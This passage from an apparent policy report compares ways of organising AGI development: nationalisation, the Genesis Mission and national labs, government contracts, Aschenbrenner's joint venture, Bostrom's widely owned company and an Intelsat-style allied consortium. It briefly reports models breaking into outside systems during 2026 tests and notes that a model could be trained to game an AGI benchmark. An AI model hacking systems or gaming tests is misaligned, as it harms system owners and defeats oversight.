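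Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a conditional case for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They cite America's record of fostering technology for the public good in space and telecommunications, and want models that serve democratic values instead of profits. Waiting until investors had abandoned a company would make it cheap to buy, but a crash might come after AGI or not at all.

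Some people in the AI industry are sympathetic to nationalisation. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

### National laboratories as hosts

The state could also leave the companies alone and build AGI at its own laboratories. The nearest thing to this is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it is about science and does not mention AGI. It directs the energy secretary to build a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories. McKenzie (2025) reports that the Energy Department's overall aim is to double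 the productivity of American research within ten years.

The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the available computing resources, and 120 to choose the first data and models. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, he was to try to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

The order itself provided no money, and all of this depended on what Congress had approved. Beaumont (2025), in *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, reports that officials said the funds came from the tax and spending law of July 2025, and notes that the administration had already cut billions of dollars from scientific research. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, denies reports that his office is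 diverting research funds to Genesis.

By late 2026 the Genesis Mission had become a large research programme. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. A consortium that the Department of Energy set up in May had grown to more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. The department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions by the first anniversary, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from consortium partners. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. Awards in October included $159 million for second-phase projects, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission,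 quantum computing initiatives*.

None of this gives the department authority over what companies train. The partners contribute tools and computing time while continuing to work on their own models. Microsoft, for example, is contributing $60 million. Burt reports that $40 million of this is cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years. The Alexander Hamilton Society essay criticises Genesis for having no way to draw on the companies' ability to build on a large scale. The consortium partly addresses this, but it does not pool its members' chips for a single training run.

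Critics also worry about who will benefit. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the government picks its partners before settling ownership and commercial terms. The order requires clear policies on both but sets no deadline for them. A commentary in the South China Morning Post contrasts Genesis with the Manhattan Project, in which private contractors worked under federal control, and concludes that the American state has declined from owner to tenant.

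The mission's first new supercomputer, Lux, only partly fits that description. Oak Ridge National Laboratory houses and operates it for the department, but the chipmaker AMD shared the cost. The laboratory reserves half of the machine's time for Genesis and the other half for paying users, including AMD.

### How far the laboratories are behind

Lux entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 in November 2026. According to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, it is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD. Its ranking is a poor guide to its AI performance, because the list tests high-precision arithmetic and AI training uses much lower precision.

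A fairer comparison converts each machine's speed into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Oak Ridge rates Lux at 20 quintillion operations a second in the same arithmetic, which is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

The department's El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses mainly for nuclear weapons work, is more powerful than Lux even on this measure, with about 44,000 chips that each roughly match an H100. A much larger machine, Solstice, is planned for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a smaller system, Equinox, would have 10,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*.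 HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops, or 20 petaflops a chip. That figure appears to assume 4-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that skips zeros. Ordinary 8-bit performance is about a quarter as high, which makes Solstice equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

Company sites are far larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, a trend that implies about 1.3 million in November 2026. The largest site by power capacity is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing equipment at 1,037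 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average.

| Machine | Operator | State in late 2026 | H100 equivalents | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Working | 10,000 | About 8 (estimate from its chips) |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Working | 44,000 | About 30 |
| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | Planned | 250,000 | About 180 (estimate from its chips) |
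| Colossus 2 | xAI | Working | 1.4 million (projection) | 946 |

If each machine sustained 40 per cent of its peak speed, repeating the training of GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about a month on all of Lux, including the half set aside for paying users, and about five hours on Colossus 2. A run fifty times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would take four years on Lux and ten days on Colossus 2.

Money could close this gap. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Tech Jack Solutions. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $30 billion, which is six times the federal commitments to Genesis that Kratsios announced and a little less than the cost of the Manhattan Project. Solstice would close less than a fifth of the gap. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers, finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice and where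 it will be located.

If companies keep doubling the record every seven months, the largest site will be about eleven times as powerful in two years. A government laboratory designed to match today's leader would therefore open far behind, even if it were finished in two years, which would be quick for a government building project. The cost of the largest site would grow more slowly than its power, because newer chips do more work for each dollar.

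One site is also only a small part of the industry's capacity. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment in total, and duplicating them at New Carlisle's rate would cost about $500 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 range from $600 billion to $700 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

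The US government could therefore afford a competitive training site if Congress wanted one, but it could not match the whole industry's spending on a budget close to a laboratory's. It would also need chips, which other buyers have already ordered. To move quickly, a laboratory project would probably have to rent company data centres or take chips from the companies' orders. Either way, it would depend on the industry much more than the phrase "national laboratory" implies.

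### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Much of the enthusiasm for both versions comes from the example of the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons quotes him as one example of a comparison that she thinks is misguiding policy.

Gibbons objects to the nuclear analogy because the two technologies do harm in different ways. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the deaths follow directly from the order. When the head of an AI company decides to release a model, the harm comes later, as large numbers of people use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to that kind of public release. Gibbons does accept that in both cases a single person can make a decision that endangers millions. She wants the government to have time and space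 to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to combine with a race to build it.

If she is right, copying the Manhattan Project would prepare the state for only part of the problem. Groves had to finish a weapon and keep it secret. Unlike a bomb, AGI would be worth little in storage, so the officials in charge would have to decide who could use it and for what, under rules that the Manhattan Project never needed.

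The best answer to Gibbons is that nuclear analogies can inform AI policy even where the technologies differ substantially. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reaches this conclusion from a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field about early development, international security, treaties and domestic safety rules.

On this view, each feature borrowed from nuclear programmes must be judged separately. The government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) contract does not depend on any property of uranium, so it could suit a data centre as well as a reactor. A state monopoly on materials depends on scarcity, so it might work for advanced chips but not for published methods. Compartmentalised secrecy suits training a model better than it suits offering a product to millions of users.

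This is a good defence of borrowing carefully from the Manhattan Project, but it offers little support for the slogan Gibbons attacks. Politicians who call for a new Manhattan Project usually mean the urgency and the race against an enemy, and seldom have DuPont's contract in mind. The urgency and the race are the parts of the comparison that most need separate arguments.

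## How would a partnership with private AI companies work?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a new Manhattan Project for AGI first among its annual recommendations. Its proposal, however, relies largely on contracts. Companies would keep doing the work, and the government would pay them and give them priority for supplies. In a closer partnership, companies would pool their staff and compute in a joint venture that takes direction from the state. In a looser one, a private company with shareholders worldwide would build AGI within limits set by a government.

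### Contracts and advance orders

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission opens its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) by asking Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Specifically, it recommends that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends that Congress direct the defense secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of two priority grades under the Defense Production Act.

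Multiyear contracts and DX-rated orders are established tools of defence purchasing. Congress usually approves spending one year at a time, but a multiyear contract can commit the Pentagon for up to five years and charge it for cancelling. A company can borrow against that commitment, which helps when a data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. Suppliers must put a DX-rated order ahead of all commercial orders and lower-rated defence orders. The Pentagon reserves the rating for a few urgent programmes, such as the mine-resistant trucks needed in Iraq in 2007. An AI company with DX-rated orders would get transformers, cables and chips before almost any other buyer.

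The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project's funding and priority, but without a laboratory, a merger or a director in General Groves's role. The proposal also leaves open who would own the models or decide when to release them. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) makes the case for haste, predicting that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power. Even if that is right, a programme on these terms might bring AGI sooner while giving the government little more say over it than any large customer has.

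Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a good test of what such contracts can achieve. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020 and aimed to deliver 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran it together, under a former drug-company executive and an army general.

Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme, relied mainly on advance purchases. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The deal guaranteed Pfizer a buyer, but Pfizer took no US money for development and so bore the risk that the vaccine wouldn't work. Moderna, a smaller company, got a more generous deal, with almost $1 billion towards development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses.

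Officials also backed six vaccines at once, two for each of three technologies, because vaccines that use the same technology can fail for the same reason. If each vaccine had an even chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Officials paid for factories to start production during the trials, knowing they might have to throw the doses away. Priority ratings helped the manufacturers get supplies.

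The programme had cost about $18 billion by late 2020. US regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines that December and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. They authorised Novavax's only in 2022, and never authorised AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, far fewer than 300 million, but vaccines had usually taken years longer to develop.

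The government could write these vaccine contracts because it knew what it wanted. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of the cases that would occur with a placebo. An independent regulator judged the trials, and the doses were easy to count. AGI has no comparable test. The Commission defines it as a system that matches or beats people in all cognitive domains, and also as one that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. If a contract had promised a large payment on the arrival of AGI, the executives who declared in September 2026 that it had arrived could have claimed the money. A benchmark would be more precise, but a company could train its model to pass it.

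AGI also differs from a vaccine in that the company that builds it still has it after selling it to the government, whereas vaccine doses are used up. Backing six companies could produce several AGIs when the government wanted only one, and each would have weights to guard and an owner to supervise. A government that funded several companies in parallel would therefore have to decide in advance what happens to the runners-up.

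A promise to buy would also give the state less influence than it had over vaccine makers, because AI companies already have customers and investors. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) explains how the Pentagon controls firms it does not own, such as Lockheed Martin. It is their main buyer, it decides who gets a security clearance, and it stations staff in their plants. An AGI contract could likewise require security clearances and resident inspectors. It could also avoid having to define AGI by paying for things officials can check, such as a secure data centre, a set of safety tests or a fixed amount of computing time.

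### A joint venture under state direction

In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will not let a start-up build superintelligence on its own. He thinks literal nationalisation is possible but expects a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI laboratories, the big cloud companies and the government would set up a joint venture through defence contracts or something similar. The laboratories would merge into it more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

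Aschenbrenner gives more attention to the chain of command. He argues that no chief executive or non-profit board should control a technology as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he writes, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time they were tested. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, because even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

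This explains why the state should be in charge, but not how its orders would reach the researchers. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights. He does not say who would make that decision, and he acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked on how to organise the project. In a joint venture, the parent companies would also care who decides, since a delay could cost them money.

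Setting up the venture would take hard bargaining. Each company would contribute researchers, chips, model weights and training methods in return for shares, and the partners would have to agree on what a set of weights is worth compared with a data centre. They would also have to decide whether the companies could keep training their own models. If so, each company would have a reason to keep its best people and ideas out of the venture.

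Fourteen American chipmakers founded Sematech, a research consortium, in 1987. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, and the members lent staff to the consortium. The members were reluctant to share their manufacturing secrets with one another, so Sematech shifted to helping their equipment suppliers. An AGI venture could not do the same, because it would need its members to pool their secrets.

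A full merger avoids that problem but removes competition. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket-launching businesses in 2006 as United Launch Alliance. The Federal Trade Commission believed the deal would harm competition but allowed it, with conditions, because it accepted the Pentagon's view that the deal served national security. The Pentagon then had essentially one company to launch its large satellites until the air force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2015. A government that merged the AI laboratories would similarly depend on the organisation it was trying to direct, with no rival to turn to if the work went badly.

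Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027, after alarming demonstrations such as AI hacking into critical systems, officials in Washington would turn sombre and ask whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected the project to be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. The intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

His technical forecast still looks plausible. Models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Construction has further to go to meet his forecast of models trained on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028. Amazon's site at New Carlisle cost about a third of that.

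His political forecast has been less accurate so far. The closest thing to a "voluntary" merger was September's White House accord, but its six signatories remain separate companies. The Super Intelligence Force does not pool their work either, since its task is to coordinate the federal government's own efforts, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

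Aschenbrenner expected frightening evidence to lead the government to step in, but when models broke into real systems, the administration asked the companies to police themselves. More evidence of danger may therefore not be enough to produce a government project. His prediction could still prove right, since his window for the project runs to 2028.

### A widely owned company

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, private companies would develop AGI and their ownership would be widely shared. He describes this as an improved version of the present arrangement. He is not strongly convinced that it is the best option, but wants it compared with proposals to develop AGI through a project like the Manhattan Project or CERN. The model can involve one company or several, and his worked example uses a single American firm called AGI Corp.

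AGI Corp's shares would trade publicly. It could be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Private investors anywhere could buy shares, and so could sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. Bostrom would welcome investment even from strategic rivals of the United States, with a possible limit of 20 per cent for any one country.

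Shares could come in three classes with the same claim on profits but different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, while Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive Class C shares.

These rules could concentrate voting power among very few shareholders. Suppose AGI Corp issued a billion Class A shares and a million Class C shares. The Class C holders would own 0.1 per cent of the company but have half the votes. A foreign fund that bought 20 per cent of the company in Class A shares would have only 10 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but the share classes would let a founder or a host government spread the profits while keeping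 control.

The US government would set safety standards for AGI Corp, vet its technical staff and block products the government considered unsafe. It could stop work on more advanced models until the company met those standards. In return for these oversight powers, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. It could also help AGI Corp get ahead by offering subsidies, restricting rivals' access to chips and letting the company buy those rivals without antitrust action.

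Investors would need reasons to believe those promises. Bostrom suggests writing them into laws and treaties, holding some intellectual property through overseas companies, and putting data centres in several countries. He also describes a technical safeguard in which foreign governments hold cryptographic keys, and American data centres run only while enough of those governments send a regular signal. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four signals, at least six countries would have to stop signalling to shut them down. The US government would probably resist giving other countries that power over its most important technology.

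The Fifth Amendment already gives foreign shareholders their main legal protection. It promises compensation if the government takes their property, and they can sue for it in American courts. A treaty would be weaker because a later act of Congress can override it. Bostrom recalls that the United States broke a wartime agreement when it cut Britain off from atomic research in 1946. However, compensation protects an investor's money much better than it protects their say in the company. Congress could still take AGI Corp if it paid, and a country that had invested to influence AGI would get money instead of influence.

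Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. The difference is small, and it concerns financial gains more than control. Which model is fairer also depends on whose position is considered, since a poor American would have an equal stake in the national project but probably no shares in AGI Corp.

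The case for open global investment is strongest if AGI is close, because governments could move towards it without first negotiating a treaty or raising huge sums. Company leaders and investors would have less reason to resist it than a government takeover. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, estimates that it would take months to set up, compared with years for an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat.

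Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, when officials would have to judge unfamiliar risks quickly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Faster AI progress would therefore make AGI Corp more like Aschenbrenner's joint venture, and its investors could rely less on its independence.

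Readers raised several objections when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. According to Algon, Wei Dai argued that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Those rewards could be enormous. One commenter recalled that Anthropic's first outside investors bought in at a valuation of about $1 billion, and by early 2026 the company was worth $380 billion. Bostrom replied that society should not retroactively confiscate what people earned under existing rules, though governments could tax the very largest gains at a higher rate.

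Another reader worried that insiders could train a superintelligence to favour them over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials can abuse a state project in the same way, and that under his model either the company or the government can block a project because both must agree to it. That is an advantage over a state monopoly if the company and the government are independent of each other. A company that relies on the government for chips, subsidies and protection from competitors may find it hard to refuse.

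Others doubted that governments would keep their promises. One commenter pointed to China's weaker property rights, and Bostrom said this made a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. He also cited strong demand for US bonds as a sign that investors still trust the United States. Events since then have weakened this second argument. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to override Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of three AI companies. The power to halt a company's work also gives officials a way to extract shares from it, much as the government obtained its golden share in US Steel.

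### What the contract would have to settle

In all of these partnerships, how much power each side actually has would depend largely on a few contract clauses. If the government pays $30 billion towards a company's next data centre and training run, for example, the two sides must agree on who holds the weights, who may deploy the model, who owns the profits and what happens if the partnership ends.

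| Clause | Terms that favour the company | Terms that favour the state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company keeps the only copy, and officials use the model through its servers | The state keeps a full copy at its own site |
| Deployment | The company decides, within the law | Nobody uses the model, inside or outside the company, without official consent |
| Profits | The company keeps them | The state takes a share or caps them |
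| Termination | The company leaves with the model and repays the state | The state keeps the model, the site and a licence to the training methods |

A company with the only copy of the weights can refuse an order and switch off the service. If the government has its own copy, it no longer faces that threat, but the company loses its best means of enforcing limits on use. If the contract forbids mass surveillance, for example, the company can't see whether officials comply when they run the model on their own machines. The copy would soon fall behind newer models, though, so the state would still need the company's researchers. The two sides could also encrypt the weights and split the key, so that neither could run the model alone.

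Existing purchasing rules would not automatically give the state broad rights to the model. The Pentagon generally gets unlimited rights in software it paid for entirely, narrower rights where costs were shared, and only the usual customer's licence for commercial products. An AI company would probably start from a model it had trained with its own money. Unless the contract set different terms, the $30 billion might buy broad rights in the additions but very few in the original model.

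The deployment clause must cover use inside the company. If officials control only public release, the company can use an unreleased model for AI research and build a better successor outside the contract. In an intelligence explosion, that loophole could matter more than anything else in the agreement. A veto over internal use would close it but also put officials in charge of the company's daily research, so they would need enough expertise to approve routine work quickly.

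How profits are split affects how each side uses its other powers. A company that keeps all the profits has a strong reason to press for early release. If the state takes half, taxpayers get a return, but the state loses revenue whenever officials block a product. A cap on the company's profits would weaken its commercial motive without giving the regulator one, though investors would want the state to bear more of the cost.

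Termination terms matter even if nobody ends the partnership, because each side will compare any compromise with what it would get by leaving. Federal agencies can normally cancel a contract at will, paying for the work done but not the profits the company expected from the rest of it. If the state could also keep the weights and the site, it could win most disputes by threatening to cancel. If the company could repay the $30 billion and leave with the model, it would be most tempted to do so just before AGI, when investors would readily lend it the money.

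OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived, so OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to new models by declaring AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft's rights would last until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. A government would need to settle who decides when AGI has arrived, and what rights it would have afterwards, before paying the company, while the company still needed the money.

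## How would an allied consortium modelled on Intelsat work?

In an allied consortium, several governments would jointly own the project, vote on its main decisions and hire companies to build the AGI, whereas a partnership with companies leaves one government in charge. The most detailed plan of this kind copies Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues for the comparison. They expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses, so they think a body that sold a service is a useful model alongside the Manhattan Project and CERN.

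### How Intelsat began

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned its own satellite network. The satellites would have orbited at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so the network would have needed many of them, and expensive ground stations. Most of the traffic was between America and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anywhere else.

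The government wanted a system that also reached poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Their report recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The armed forces also disliked AT&T's plan, because they preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple, even portable, ground stations.

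The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made it US policy to build the satellite system with other countries. It also provided for a new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which by its own account was founded as a private corporation on 1 February 1963 (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. AT&T could invest in the system but could no longer own it.

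The United States had not discussed any of this with other governments before the Act passed. It then kept the negotiations small, leaving out the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there and developing countries to demand one vote each. The Europeans bargained as a bloc to get better terms, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the Act.

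The talks went quickly partly because the agreements were only interim. Forethought explains that both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The United States agreed to renegotiate later in return for control during the early years, when the members would choose the type of satellite.

### The votes of 1964

Each Intelsat member had votes equal to its quota, which was also its share of costs and ownership. Negotiators set the quotas from forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 per cent between them, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room.

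MacAskill and Hadshar give the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because if newcomers take 17 per cent, the founders keep 83 per cent of their original quotas, and 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists the American quota as 61.0, which brings the nineteen quotas to exactly 100 and the American minimum to 50.6 per cent. The 60.1 is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped, and the report's conclusion that newcomers could never end the American majority still holds.

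That majority was enough to settle ordinary business. But for fourteen kinds of decision, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5. These decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of the service, the terms for new members and the fee paid to COMSAT. The United States therefore needed 73.5 votes out of 100. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them and the European members had 30.5, so even if the first three all agreed, the United States still needed at least four votes from Europe.

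The Europeans could not block every decision indefinitely. If the members had not agreed after 60 days on the satellites for the first global system, or on budgets, contracts and launches for the early phases, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that number. They would fall short once new members diluted their quotas, but the United States could then seek the new members' votes as well. If new members had taken up their full 17 per cent, they could have supplied the usual 12.5 votes without European support. The United States therefore needed consent from other members, but not from any particular one. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

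Intelsat contracted out the building of its satellites. COMSAT, which managed the system, invited companies to bid, and any contract above $500,000 needed the members' approval. Members' industries got work in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. Contractors had to disclose inventions that came directly from the work, and every member could use these in the system without paying royalties.

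Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. Its network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing and eight years after Kennedy committed the United States to the idea of a global satellite system.

### How the bargain changed

Talks on the permanent agreement began in February 1969 and took more than two years. The agreement came into force in February 1973 and reduced American power considerably. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, whatever its share of the traffic. COMSAT's contract to manage the system would end after six years.

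A substantive decision now needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could no longer pass a proposal alone, and needed at least three other governors with a combined 26.7 per cent. It could still stop the others from reaching two thirds, but they could outvote it under the second rule unless at least three other governors sided with it.

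Intelsat's monopoly also weakened. In the 1960s the United States had protected it by controlling access to rockets, since Western Europe had none of its own. According to Forethought, a 1965 presidential memorandum barred launches of rival communications satellites from the United States. When France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974, they had to agree not to use the satellite commercially. Europe's own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979, and European countries opened a regional satellite system in the early 1980s. Under the permanent agreement, Intelsat could only make recommendations about such systems.

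In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and from 1988 fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business. The US Congress passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), known as the ORBIT Act, to privatise Intelsat fully. Intelsat transferred its business to a Bermuda company on 18 July 2001, ending its 37 years as a treaty body, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

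### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 MacAskill published a plan for an AGI project along the same lines, with a draft treaty in plain English. He describes it as work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not plan to continue this research. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

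Forethought summarises the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Partners would have votes, which gives them more influence than in Belfield's allied project, where they pay for access and the United States consults them.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei". He concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative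 to one country making every decision.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. India, with almost 18 per cent of the world's people, would get about 0.9 per cent of the project. The remaining 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries would vote. Countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board.

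The project would contract the technical work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise do. MacAskill wants the project to have a big enough lead to stop and start during an intelligence explosion, and would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. To protect against an American takeover, he would divide the encrypted weights among the founders and give each government a way to shut down the data centres.

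Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also have to let the project check that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. The largest private sites could reach the 10²⁷ limit in about ten days. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

Countries that stayed outside would be in good standing if they verifiably did not exceed the limit without permission and did not attack members. They would get a share of the profits, paid access to the models that the project chose to open up, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would also be able to buy advanced chips. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. A country without its own frontier developers would have a good reason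 to comply, since it would give up little. China would give up a great deal, and losing trade would hurt it less if its own models were nearly as good as the project's.

### Who could outvote whom

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty puts these in the second group:

- which company gets the contract
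- limits on what the AI should aim at and obey
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to pass the commercial rights to a company
- whether to turn away a country that wants to join
- whether a country is in good standing
- enforcement of the rules and amendments to the treaty

If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds threshold. If the eight hold equal stakes of 1.875 per cent and one of them objects, the remaining founders have 65.1 per cent and need votes from other countries. If China had bought the whole 23 per cent, one dissenting founder could join China and the holders of the 10 per cent to block the decision.

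The result is very different if companies buy the 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. Once all the shares were sold, companies and individuals would need to own at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. The United States could also have this control on the first day, because the 23 per cent goes on sale in stages and unsold shares presumably have no votes either.

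Forethought also describes the American share as a flat "52% of votes". That is consistent with votes in proportion to equity only if every share carries a vote. If the 52 per cent is fixed, the United States keeps it whoever buys the rest, the other voting countries divide the remaining 48 per cent, and selling shares to companies cannot give the United States two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty is also unclear about the 10 per cent, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members have.

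The table shows how many of the eight other founders the United States would need to reach two thirds with no other support.

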